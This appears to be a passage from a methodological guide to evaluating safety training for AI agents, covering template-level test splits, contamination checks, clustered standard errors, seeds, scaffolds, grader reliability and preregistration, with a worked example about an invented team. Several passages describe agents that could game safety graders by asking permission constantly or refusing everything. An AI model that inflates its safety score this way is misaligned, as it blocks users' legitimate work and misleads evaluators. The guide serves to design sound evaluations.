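Chance can leave a small test set without an important kind of scenario. If 4 of the 40 templates involve payments, there is a 22% chance that none of them will be among the 12 in the confirmatory test. This has happened in real benchmarks. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading forms, assigned whole templates to its splits and had only 11 for testing. Government and immigration forms made up more than a quarter of the training templates, but the test had none. In Lee's benchmark, all the ambiguous test questions came from two families in one business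 domain, so the test never exercised the agent's main method for detecting ambiguity. The invented team can avoid this by first sorting its templates by type of action, then applying the hash within each type. It has to do this before the draw, because redrawing a split because the team dislikes it is another way to choose a result.

The team then freezes the lists by putting the complete test set in a file, including the tools, the starting state of each environment and any notes for the grader, and publishing the file's hash. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but if anyone later drops or rewrites a scenario, the file will no longer match. This also protects against leakage caused by excluding difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which were often the hardest, so its test no longer represented the people it made claims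 about. Dropping "ambiguous" payment scenarios could make an agent test unrepresentative in the same way.

Somebody who doesn't write generation prompts, choose filters or train models should hold the confirmatory set. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that in prediction competitions an impartial third party holds the test data, whereas most scientists can see their whole dataset while they build a model. The holder should also delay running the untrained baseline on the confirmatory set, because the team could use the list of templates it fails to decide what to train on. The baseline's measured rate of 30% on the other templates is enough for planning.

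Finally, the holder checks the finished training data for near-duplicates of the test. Even after a careful split, a language model that writes new training scenarios can accidentally produce one very close to a test scenario. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, converted each user request and its tool descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and found the most similar training example for each test example. It reported the highest similarity, the average, and the share of test examples that stayed below thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. The highest values matter most because a low average can hide a few copies. The holder should read the closest pairs and remove duplicates from the training data, leaving the frozen test unchanged.

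After finding the five phrases, Lee added an automatic test that fails whenever a phrase in the synonym list matches only test questions. The holder can also search generation prompts this way with little effort.

None of these checks can prove that the split is clean. Abouzahra's audit found no exact overlap between training and evaluation scenarios, but the paper notes that this doesn't rule out shared templates or scenarios with the same logical structure. The audit also doesn't show whether the base model's pretraining data included similar material. A team that uses a public benchmark can't remove that risk by splitting the scenarios differently.

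### The cost of having few templates

Splitting by template makes the test fairer, but the 72 confirmatory scenarios still come from only 12 templates. The more strongly outcomes within a template are correlated, the further this raises the standard error above 5.4 points.

Write *v* for the variance of a single outcome and ρ for the correlation between two outcomes from the same template. The variance of the total for six scenarios consists of six variances and 30 covariances, one for each ordered pair:

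6*v* + 30ρ*v* = 6*v*(1 + 5ρ).

Independent scenarios would give 6*v*, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 5ρ. In general, with *m* scenarios per template, the factor is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Assuming a correlation of 0.3 for this example, the factor is 2.5. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.5, rising from 5.4 to 8.5 percentage points, and the 72 scenarios provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. A 95% interval around a measured rate of 30% would run from about 13% to 47%. Selection also exaggerates gains more. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of ten useless candidates would appear to gain about 13 points instead of 8.3.

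Writing more scenarios for the same templates helps very little:

| Confirmatory test | Scenarios | Standard error at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 templates, 6 scenarios each | 72 | 8.5 points |
| 12 templates, 12 scenarios each | 144 | 7.9 points |
| 24 templates, 6 scenarios each | 144 | 6.0 points |
| 36 templates, 2 scenarios each | 72 | 6.2 points |

With 12 templates, the standard error can't fall below 7.2 points however many scenarios the team writes. Spreading the same number of scenarios across 36 templates, with two scenarios each, would give a much more precise estimate than the current design. But new templates take more work than new variants, and the team can't train on any template used in the test.

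The comparison with the baseline may be somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. If the trained agent and the baseline attempt the same scenarios, a template that is hard for both lowers or raises both rates, and this shared effect partly cancels out in the difference. The precision then depends on how strongly the differences between the two correlate within a template, which the team can estimate only roughly from the 8 development templates.

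Clustering can change what a study can conclude. In Lee's test, the new agent beat a larger model by 23.7 points, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5. Lee computed this interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test tasks with replacement to measure how much the result varies. When Lee resampled whole template families instead of individual tasks, the interval included zero. Lee concludes that the evidence is better for the effect's direction than for its size.

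A study can split by family and still overlook this. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studies why agents sometimes carry out actions that they judge should be blocked. One of its splits uses nine scenario families to build interventions on the models and three other families, with 60 scenarios in total, to test them. Its confidence intervals treat each held-out scenario as the statistical unit. This is better than counting every combination of scenario and intervention as a new observation, but it could still overstate the precision. If the three families are equally large and the correlation is again 0.3, the 60 scenarios provide only as much information as about nine independent ones.

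### What Plaut's split rules out

Plaut's study takes several of these precautions. Plaut collected and graded all 3,888 trajectories before using the three seeds to divide the 144 tasks in half. Only pairs from the 72 training tasks entered the training data.

Plaut repeated this for every combination of four models, two graders, five orders of training, two limits on how far training could move the model, two sizes of the trainable add-on, and the three seeds. This comes to 480 configurations. The main result is a ratio:

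persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A value of 100% means that helpfulness training preserved all of the earlier safety gains, and 0% means that it erased them. The average was 84% under both limits, with 95% intervals of 79% to 90% and 76% to 94%. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the helpfulness gains, with average persistence of 11% and 4%.

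Plaut divided the tasks and used that division to determine which pairs could be used, so no model trained on trajectories from its own test tasks. Plaut also swapped the graders for testing, which guarded against the quirks of either one. One of the four models, NeMo 12B, was kept out of the data collection. The other three may have trained partly on their own outputs, but NeMo's results were similar, which suggests that training on their own outputs doesn't explain the findings.

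Selection effects were still possible because trajectories and scores existed for all 144 tasks before any split and could influence the design. For example, the decision to add proprietary models to the data collection rested partly on results from tasks that later served as test tasks. Over three random halvings, about 126 of the 144 tasks would be expected to serve as test tasks at least once, so the study had no fixed set of tasks held out from every decision. Any resulting selection effect is probably mild, because the scores that influenced the design came from models before Plaut's training, and nothing in the paper suggests that Plaut chose a training method by its test results.

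The rotation also keeps the result from depending on one lucky choice of test tasks. A team with 144 tasks could get both benefits by keeping about 40 untouched from the start and rotating the rest.

Similar tasks may also have ended up on opposite sides of the split. Plaut divided individual tasks at random, and the paper doesn't describe keeping tasks with the same toolkit together. If four tasks share a toolkit, a random halving has only a 12% chance of putting all four on the same side. A model could then learn in training to be careful with a particular set of medical or banking tools and be tested with the same tools.

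This would affect the claim that safety training made the agents safer more than it would affect the 84% persistence figure. Suppose the true safety gain is 1.0 points on the 0-to-3 scale and 0.8 of it persists. If familiarity with the tools adds 0.2 to both figures, the measured gain rises by 20%, but persistence rises only from 80% to 83%.

The two graders also followed the same written instructions. For safety, Plaut used ToolEmu's original prompt, which instructs the grader to lower an agent's score for taking risky actions without first asking the user's permission. An agent that learns to ask constantly could therefore score well on safety with both graders. The separate helpfulness score partly guards against this, since it would drop if the agent stopped completing tasks.

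The same seed set both the division of tasks and the randomness in training, so nobody can tell whether a better result from one seed came from easier test tasks or from training that went better. This doesn't bias the average, and Plaut's intervals allow for variation across tasks, graders and seeds together. But measuring how much the outcome would vary from retraining alone requires several training runs on the same division. Training with three seeds on each of three divisions would measure this, but it would take three times as many training runs.

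### Testing within one benchmark and beyond it

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that how a team splits its data determines which kind of generalisation it measures. A stricter split supports a broader claim about generalisation.

| What the split keeps apart | What training and test can still share | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | The scenarios themselves | The agent is safer in scenarios it trained on |
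| Scenarios | Templates and tools | It is safer in new variants of familiar situations |
| Templates | Tools, authors and grading rules | It is safer in new situations of the kind this benchmark contains |
| Tool families | Authors and grading rules | It is safer with tools it didn't train on |
| Benchmarks | Sometimes source material or pretraining data | It is safer in situations that other people devised |

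Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, split the prompts within each of 15 benchmarks (12,538 prompts in total), using about 60% to find a "direction" for editing models and the other 40% to measure the edit's effect. The direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They use it to change the weights of other models built from the same base, without training them. Across eight versions of a small Llama model, the main form of the edit raised the average safety score by 8.5 points out of 100.

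No prompt appeared on both sides of the split, but both sides came from the same benchmarks, so they could share authors, phrasing and typical topics. Han and Takahashi therefore claim "within-suite generalization, not out-of-suite robustness". The 8.5 points are evidence that the edit works on more prompts like the ones used to build it, but they don't show how it would do on a benchmark that played no part in the method.

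Sharing a benchmark doesn't always make results look better. In one variation, Han and Takahashi took the harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, instead of from the benchmarks. They tried this on two models that had done poorly with the original version. The original edit had made both models refuse more harmless requests, and the Alpaca version made them refuse fewer. The safety gain fell from 4.6 to 1.6 points on one model and rose from 0.5 to 1.1 on the other. Because they picked these two models for their poor results, some of the improvement may be a selection effect.

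Testing on new kinds of tools is a middle option between splitting one benchmark and using a wholly different one. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) trains agents to forget certain information and not recover it by searching with tools. To check that ordinary tool use had survived, the study added 40 tasks with four kinds of tools absent from the final training stage, including airline booking and spreadsheets. Performance stayed within 5 points of its level before that stage. The study presents this as evidence only about the tasks it tested, not about longer or messier work.

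To support the broadest claim, the invented team could run its agent on ToolEmu as well as on its own 72 confirmatory scenarios. If the agent also asks more often there, the habit probably doesn't depend on how the team writes scenarios. A poor result would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the agent learned something too narrow, or it could arise because ToolEmu also tests for other failures, such as guessing a missing dose, and grades severity on a scale instead of counting unsafe actions. The confirmatory test is therefore better for checking whether the training did what the team intended, and ToolEmu for checking how far the effect extends.

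The team should check that the second benchmark is separate. Zavrak's third dataset combined sessions from the first two with some more harmless ones, and Zavrak says it isn't an independent benchmark. The web-agent benchmark in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* also reuses material from several older ones, so an agent could train on one of those and then be tested on adapted versions of the same tasks. The team also has to name its outside benchmark before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several and report the one on which its agent looks safest.

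## Fixing seeds, prompts, scaffolds and graders

Even with a clean split, the same training method can produce quite different unsafe-action rates. Some of the variation is random, for example from the order of the training data. The rest comes from the team's choices, such as which prompt, scaffold or grader to use. The team should average over the random variation and make these choices before it sees any results.

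### Which seeds to fix and which to vary

An evaluation of safety training involves at least five random processes, and each can have its own seed.

| Random process | What changes with the seed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Which templates go into the confirmatory test | Fix it once, using the published salt |
| Data generation | Which trajectories become training data | Fix it for a claim about one dataset, vary it for a claim about the method |
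| Training | The order of the data and the starting values of any new weights | Vary it, with a new seed for each run |
| Output sampling | The agent's choices and the replies of simulated tools | Vary it, with equally many attempts for every arm |
| Grading | A model grader's verdict on borderline trajectories | Keep the settings fixed and average repeated verdicts |

The split between training and confirmatory scenarios has to stay fixed, because redrawing it would put confirmatory scenarios into the training data. Giving each process its own seed, which Plaut's study did not do, lets the team see where the variation comes from.

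Data generation is an easily overlooked source of variation. If a team generates one set of trajectories and trains five agents on it, the results show only how much training outcomes vary on that dataset. Another team following the same recipe will get different trajectories, and perhaps worse ones. To claim that the recipe works, the team needs to generate new data for each run, or at least for some runs.

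It is better to average results over seeds than to tune the seed. A learning rate that works well will probably work well again on similar data, so it makes sense to search for a good one. But a seed only sets an arbitrary order and arbitrary starting values, and its effect changes when the data changes slightly. Picking the best of several seeds therefore mostly produces best-of-*k* inflation.

The simplest protection is to write down the seeds in advance, for example 1 to 5, and report the average over all of them. The team also needs a rule for failed runs. If a machine crashes, the team can restart the run with the same seed. If the training itself goes wrong and produces a broken agent, that is a result of the method and belongs in the average.

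### How many training runs a comparison needs

Suppose an arm has *R* training runs, each run is tested on the same *S* scenarios, and the agent makes *K* attempts at each. The variance of the arm's mean unsafe-action rate is approximately

σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(scenario)/*S* + σ²(sampling)/(*R* × *S* × *K*).

The first term comes from differences between training runs, the second from differences between scenarios, and the third from chance in individual attempts. If scenarios share templates, the second term grows by the clustering factor from the previous section. The formula leaves out the possibility that a run is unusually good or bad at particular scenarios, which would add a term that shrinks as *R* × *S* grows.

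More scenarios reduce the last two terms but do nothing to the first. Suppose the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the team trains three agents on its safety data and three on neutral data. The run term is 4²/3 = 5.3 for each arm. The variances of the two arms add up, so the standard error on the difference is

√(5.3 + 5.3) = 3.3 points,

even with an unlimited number of scenarios. A measured improvement of 6 points would be less than two standard errors from zero. Testing both arms on the same scenarios cancels much of the scenario term, but it can't cancel the run term, because each run has its own luck.

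The team also has to estimate the spread between runs from the same few runs, which widens the intervals further. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean with many runs, 2.78 with five runs and 4.30 with three. This table shows the resulting intervals if the runs in each arm have an observed standard deviation of 4 points.

| Runs per arm | Standard errors either side, one arm | 95% interval, one arm | 95% interval, difference between arms |
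|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±35.9 points | ±17.2 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±9.9 points | ±9.1 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±5.0 points | ±5.8 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±2.9 points | ±3.8 points |

The last column assumes that both arms have the same true spread, so the runs from both arms help estimate it. This is why the interval for the difference is sometimes narrower than the interval for one arm. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval for one arm. At about 20 GPU-hours per run, as in Plaut's study, five runs in each of two arms would take about 200 GPU-hours.

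A common mistake is to pool the trajectories from three runs on 72 scenarios and treat them as 216 independent observations. At a rate of 30%, this gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which shrinks towards zero as the team adds scenarios, even with only three runs. Treating each run's score as one observation avoids this. But an interval based only on the runs doesn't account for the choice of scenarios, because every run faces the same ones. To make a claim about new scenarios, the team also has to resample its templates.

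Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the spread between runs for a related problem, in which ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two general instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each, and repeated every setting with five seeds. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests and used a grading model to measure the share that the checkpoint fulfilled, which the paper calls the harmfulness score.

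Five Llama models trained for four epochs on the same data, but with different seeds, scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Random sampling of the models' answers contributed to this gap, but with 440 requests, sampling alone should produce an average range of no more than about 5 points across five models. The 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, the figure used above. Since this was the largest gap in the study, the usual spread is probably smaller.

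Five seeds were still enough to establish a large effect, since every combination of open model and dataset became more harmful than the original model. Smaller effects were less clear. On average, the Llama models were more harmful when they sampled their answers than when they always chose the most probable next word, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have found the opposite.

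The 4 points are only a rough planning figure, because they come from small chat models that weren't being trained to be safer. The invented team should replace the figure with the spread among its own development runs. The study also shows why an arm trained on neutral data is useful. Training on almost any data can change how safe a model is, and comparing the safety-trained agent with the untrained one can't separate that change from the effect of the safety data.

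### Why a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer. But models on shared servers often give different answers, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

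Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the problem mainly to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one ranks first. The model then generates every later token from different preceding text. An agent might issue a different search command, get different files back and take different actions.

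In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested language models as judges of partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They set their reliability requirements before collecting data. In one test, a judge ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, and a day later they sent exactly the same requests again. They required 99 identical rankings and got 78, even though none of the information the provider returned about the model had changed.

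In a follow-up, repeated requests produced the same ranking 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the delay didn't cause the disagreement. Changing provider didn't solve the problem, since typical agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. Some providers return a "fingerprint" meant to identify the version of the system that answered. At one of them, responses with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often than responses with different ones.

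Running the model on one's own hardware helped more. Zhu and Zhang used software designed to make results independent of batch size, and 98.7% of well-formed rankings agreed when the server was otherwise quiet. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%. A team that needs exact repeatability should therefore test for it under realistic load.

Ranking ten candidates is unusually sensitive to noise, because swapping any two changes the result. An unsafe-action rate averaged over many scenarios should be much more stable, but even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee that sampling noise is gone. The invented team should make several attempts at each scenario, at the temperature it will use in deployment, and save every trajectory. It should also mix the two arms' requests in a random order, so that heavy traffic or a change at the provider affects both arms.

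### How much scaffolds, providers and formats matter

Scaffolds can change an agent's score as much as a training intervention might. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The prompt mattered less on a simpler test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeating a single setup produced similar variation.

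The company that hosts a model can also affect the result. Epoch AI found that the same open models scored differently at different providers. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and one always used the same level of reasoning, regardless of what the evaluator requested. Willison points out that tool calling is especially vulnerable, because a provider has to reproduce the exact format that the model learned in training. The choice of host therefore matters more for agents than for chatbots.

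These errors can make an agent look safer than it is. A failed request normally lowers the score on a programming benchmark, but in the invented team's test, an agent whose connection drops before it deletes anything is counted as safe. If 10% of trajectories break off this way, a true unsafe-action rate of 30% appears as about 27%. The team might then credit its training with an improvement caused by an unreliable provider.

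*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three different ones, for 62,808 scored answers in total. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the answers.

Much of the apparent effect of the scaffold came from the question format. Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split up a task. A version that kept them recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. Gringras then gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On three safety benchmarks, the open-ended format raised measured safety by 6 to 20 points. On a test of social bias, for example,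 the score rose from 83.0% to 99.2%, largely because models could say that a passage didn't contain enough information.

Averages across models can also hide a scaffold's large effects on individual models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Both arms therefore need the same scaffold, because a team can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

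The scaffolds in this study had no outside tools, and the benchmarks consisted of questions rather than tasks, so the figures may not apply to agents that take actions such as deleting files. But they show that a change seemingly unrelated to safety can have as large an effect as a sizeable gain from training.

### What to freeze

The team should record the exact seeds, prompts, scaffolds and graders before it runs the confirmatory test. A description such as "GPT-4 with a standard prompt" is too vague.

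| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | For open weights, the file's hash and any compression; for a served model, the dated version, provider and dates of use |
| Prompts | The full text of system messages, instructions and worked examples |
| Scaffold | The code version, tools, memory, and limits on steps, tokens and time |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings, and the number of attempts per scenario |
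| Retries | Which errors allow another attempt, how many the agent gets, and how to count a final failure |
| Refusals | Whether a refusal counts as safe, unsafe or a separate outcome |
| Exclusions | Which trajectories to remove, under a rule that ignores the arm and the score |
| Grader | The model version, full instructions, settings, and rule for unclear verdicts |

Vaccaro asks for the exact wording of prompts because even small changes in formatting can affect behaviour. A dated model name is better than a general one, but it doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. Zhu and Zhang note that a provider can keep the weights fixed while changing the system that serves them.

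The rule for scoring refusals can greatly change the measured benefit of safety training. Suppose the untrained agent acts unsafely in 22 of 72 scenarios and refuses 2, while the trained agent acts unsafely in 12 and refuses 15. If refusals count as safe, the unsafe-action rate falls from 30.6% to 16.7%, a gain of 13.9 percentage points. If the team excludes refusals, the rate falls from 31.4% to 21.1%, a gain of 10.4 points. The team could also retry each refusal until the agent acts. If one of the untrained agent's retries and five of the trained agent's are unsafe, the gain is 8.3 points. All three rules are defensible, so the team should choose one in advance and report the refusal rate separately.

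The retry rule should cover only technical errors, because an agent that gets another chance whenever it does something odd will look safer than it is. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored them as failures if they still didn't succeed. The invented team's equivalent would be to report trajectories that still fail as a separate outcome and check whether one arm has more of them.

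Code that reads the answers needs the same care. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's blog post about the scaffold study, describes a bug in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers. The bug created a false gap of 48 points, but the scores looked plausible enough to escape notice. Detecting refusals by keywords, a common method, would have created or reversed five findings. The post also reports that safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore got different results when they ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model. They traced the differences to token limits and how their code read answers.

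Freezing a setting doesn't ensure that the software uses it. Gringras had planned a limit of 2,048 tokens for scaffolded models, but a configuration error limited every condition to 1,024. GPT-5.2 didn't accept a temperature setting, so Gringras repeated the main analysis without that model. A short trial on development scenarios can catch such problems if somebody reads the complete requests and responses.

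### Checking the grader first

A team needs to know how noisy a model grader is before relying on it. Zhu and Zhang learned this from their first test, in which a judge scored four candidate solutions and then scored them again shortly afterwards. The individual scores barely moved, but the typical correlation between the two rankings was only 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required. In about 84% of the tasks, all four candidates were right or all four were wrong, so the judge had little to rank, and tiny changes in nearly equal scores kept changing the order. A small trial would have shown that the requirement could not be met.

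A different metric could have hidden the failure of their next-day test. In the same 100 repeated requests, only 78% of the full rankings matched, but the top candidate matched 95% of the time and 98.6% of pairwise comparisons came out in the same order. If they had chosen the metric after seeing these results, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. They reported a failure because they had committed in advance to using the full ranking as the metric.

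A team that reports an unsafe-action rate should measure how consistent its grader is on the kind of verdict that the evaluation uses. The team could have the grader score 50 development trajectories five times each and count how many receive conflicting verdicts. Most of these will probably be borderline cases, such as an agent that asks a vague question and then acts before the user replies.

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise. If the grader calls a borderline trajectory unsafe 80% of the time, a majority of three verdicts will do so 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. The team has to choose the number of verdicts in advance and use them all, because asking again only when a verdict seems wrong lets the team's expectations influence the score.

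Asking a grader the same question repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent bias. An early version of Zhu and Zhang's judge answered "A" or "B" to say whether a solution was correct, and swapping the meanings of the two letters tended to reverse the ranking of the candidates. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked each question with both meanings and averaged the results. Such biases are another reason for a person to check a sample of a safety grader's verdicts. The team should also remove signs of which arm produced each trajectory, as Gringras did with traces of the scaffold and the models' references to themselves.

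### One specification, a random sample or all of them

Freezing every choice prevents the team from selecting a favorable one later, but the result might still depend on the choices it froze. In Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, the 2,430 specifications gave results from strongly negative to above 1, on an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could honestly have fixed any one of them in advance, but the conclusion would have depended on which one.

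Some of those specifications arguably measure different effects. Changing the outlier rule changes how an effect is measured, whereas using a more extreme anchor may change the effect itself. A claim about language models in general therefore needs support from more than one specification, but the wide spread doesn't mean that every result is unreliable.

There are three defensible policies.

**Fixing one specification in advance** suits a claim about a particular deployment. If a team will release its agent with one scaffold and one system prompt, those are the right ones to test, and others matter less. This policy also needs the fewest evaluation runs and makes clear which number is the main result. However, the claim should cover only that setup, and the team shouldn't choose the setup because it did well in development.

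**The team can test a random sample of specifications** when it wants to make a broader claim but there are too many combinations to run. Suppose it considers six prompts, four scaffolds and two temperatures reasonable, which gives 48 ways to produce trajectories. With three trained agents, three comparison agents and 72 scenarios, running all 48 would take 20,736 trajectories, while a random sample of 12 would take 5,184. If the gain has a standard deviation of 5 points across specifications, the sample average will typically be within about 1.4 points of the average over all 48, ignoring other sources of noise. The team should publish the full list first, then draw the sample with a random number it doesn't control, as it did for the split.

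**Running all the alternatives and showing a specification curve** is suitable when the alternatives take few resources to run or people disagree about which is best. The curve plots the result of every specification from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced it. If all the large gains come from one grader, readers can see that the finding depends on that grader. Gringras used a curve with 384 specifications. The harm from map-reduce was statistically significant under every scoring method. The much smaller effect of a scaffold with a second "critic" agent was significant in only 43.5% of specifications, so a paper with a single specification could have reported it as significant or not significant.

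The shape of the curve depends on which specifications the team includes, so it shouldn't be read as a vote. Adding twenty versions of a poor grader would make that grader's results look dominant, so the list should contain only choices the team would defend individually. The team should also be cautious about the ends of the curve, since the best of several hundred specifications will look good even if the training did nothing.

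To check whether chance could explain the whole specification curve, the team can randomly swap the two arms' results for some templates, keeping each template's scenarios together, and recompute every specification. It can repeat this a thousand times and count how often the median gain is at least as large as the one it observed. This accounts for chance variation among templates, but a claim about the training method still depends on having enough training runs.

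Whichever policy the team uses, Vaccaro's rule requires it to define the full set of specifications in advance and report every result from that set. The team can then run several specifications on the confirmatory scenarios, because the results don't determine which specifications it reports.

Sometimes the most extreme result is the one to measure. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The equivalent for safety is the highest unsafe-action rate across the settings that users can choose. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing all these settings, including unusual combinations. Taking the worst of many noisy results will usually make the agent look somewhat less safe than it is in any one setting, but for a safety claim that error is more acceptable than making the agent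 look too safe.

These policies can be combined. The hypothetical team could report the results from its deployment setup as the main result and save every trajectory. It could then score the saved trajectories with all six combinations of two graders and three exclusion rules, without running the agent again. If it has compute left, it could test a random sample of other prompts and scaffolds to see whether the agent still asks before acting when someone else builds the software around it.

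## Committing to a plan and recording every run

Freezing the split, seeds, prompts and grader doesn't by itself show readers when the team froze them or how many other runs came before the ones in the paper. To establish the timing, the team can preregister its plan by publishing a dated version before it has results. It can also disclose the other runs by sharing a run ledger, which is a record of every run it starts.

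### What a registration adds to a fixed split

Suppose the hypothetical team has trained five agents on its safety data and five on neutral data, using seeds it wrote down in advance, and tested all ten on the 72 confirmatory scenarios. It still has many ways to reach a favourable conclusion. It could compare the median runs instead of the averages, count only severe actions, remove trajectories in which the agent "misread the task", or train three more agents because the result was borderline.

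A registration names one primary outcome, the single number on which the main claim depends. The team can still report as many secondary results as it likes, but it can't present the luckiest one as its main finding. The registration also gives a decision rule for which values of the primary outcome will count as success, failure or no clear answer, and lists the trajectories the team will exclude.

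A stopping rule specifies when the team will stop collecting data. Suppose the training has no effect, and the team tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after each batch of runs and stops as soon as it finds one. It will find a false difference about 8% of the time with two equal batches and about 14% with five.

Training can have a hidden stopping rule too. The blogger nostalgebraist raises this concern about the system card for Claude 4, the document in which Anthropic describes how it tested that model. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. From this, the blogger infers an unstated rule of continuing until enough evaluations pass. Such a rule could let an unsafe model pass by luck. Suppose the invented team stops at the first snapshot that scores 20% or lower on 72 scenarios, and every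 snapshot has a true unsafe-action rate of 30%. Each snapshot has about a 3% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 snapshots passes is nearly half.

Finally, registering a plan gives the team a fixed version against which to report deviations. Vaccaro accepts changes to the plan if the researcher discloses and justifies them. A useful note would give the date of the change, what the team had seen by then, and the result under both the old and new plans.

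Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Registration may cause this difference by reducing selection, but researchers who choose to register may also differ from those who don't.

### Vaccaro's template and a worked example

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments with AI agents. It covers the models, prompts and settings discussed in the previous section, and the date of access for any model that a company serves over the internet. Researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For a confirmatory analysis, they give the outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, which can include a minimum effect size. If a language model grades the outputs, they explain how they will handle graders that disagree or refuse to answer. They also state where they will publish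 the raw outputs and code, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

Researchers filling in the template also report how many prompts they tried during piloting, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts and registers the last one. This is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it, since the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern.

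Here is how the invented team might fill in a registration. All the details are made up.

| Field | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Existing data | None of the ten agents exists yet. No model has attempted the confirmatory scenarios, whose file hash is public. |
| Hypothesis | Training on the safety data lowers the unsafe-action rate more than training on the same amount of neutral data. |
| Training | One base model, identified by its file hash; three passes through the data; a fixed learning rate; the last checkpoint. |
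| Runs | Five per arm. The seeds come from the first draw of a named public lottery after registration. |
| Scenarios | The 72 confirmatory scenarios from 12 templates, plus 60 unused routine tasks in which the agent has no reason to ask. Three attempts at each. |
| Primary outcome | The neutral arm's mean unsafe-action rate minus the safety arm's, on the 72 scenarios. |
| Grader | A named version with its full instructions. The majority of three verdicts decides. A person who can't see the arm settles unreadable verdicts. |
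| Refusals | They count as safe in the primary outcome. The team also reports the refusal rate. |
| Exclusions | Only trajectories that a technical fault still interrupts after three retries, with the number for each arm. |
| Decision rule | The method "works" if the 95% interval for the primary outcome lies above zero and the interval for routine tasks rules out a fall of more than 10 points in the share finished without a needless question. If only the first condition holds, the agent is "safer, but possibly too cautious". If the primary interval lies below zero, the method "does harm". Any other result is "inconclusive". |
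| Stopping rule | Ten runs, with no look at the scores until all have finished, and no extra runs. A crashed run restarts with the same seed. A run that produces a broken agent stays in the average. |
| Pilot history | 14 candidates, nine prompts and two graders, all on the 48 development scenarios. The chosen candidate cut the unsafe-action rate there from 30% to 15%. |
| Exploratory analyses | Results by template and by severity of the action. |
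| Deviations | A dated log, published with the results. |
| Sharing | Code, run ledger, manifests and all trajectories. |

Readers can use the pilot history to judge the 15-point gain on the development scenarios. The standard error of one rate measured on 48 scenarios is about 6.6 points. If 14 candidates had no effect and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be on average 1.70 standard errors below the true rate, which would look like a gain of about 11 points. Readers who knew only about the winning candidate would have no reason to suspect that selection had contributed to its gain.

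The condition on routine tasks prevents an agent that always asks from counting as a success. Before registering its plan, the team should work out how trivial strategies like this one would score under its decision rule. If "always ask" or "refuse everything" would count as success, the rule needs another condition.

The team should also check that the test is precise enough. Suppose the runs within each arm have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measured reduction varies between templates with a standard deviation of 12 points, including chance in individual attempts. The standard error of the primary outcome is then about

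√(4²/5 + 4²/5 + 12²/12) = 4.3 points.

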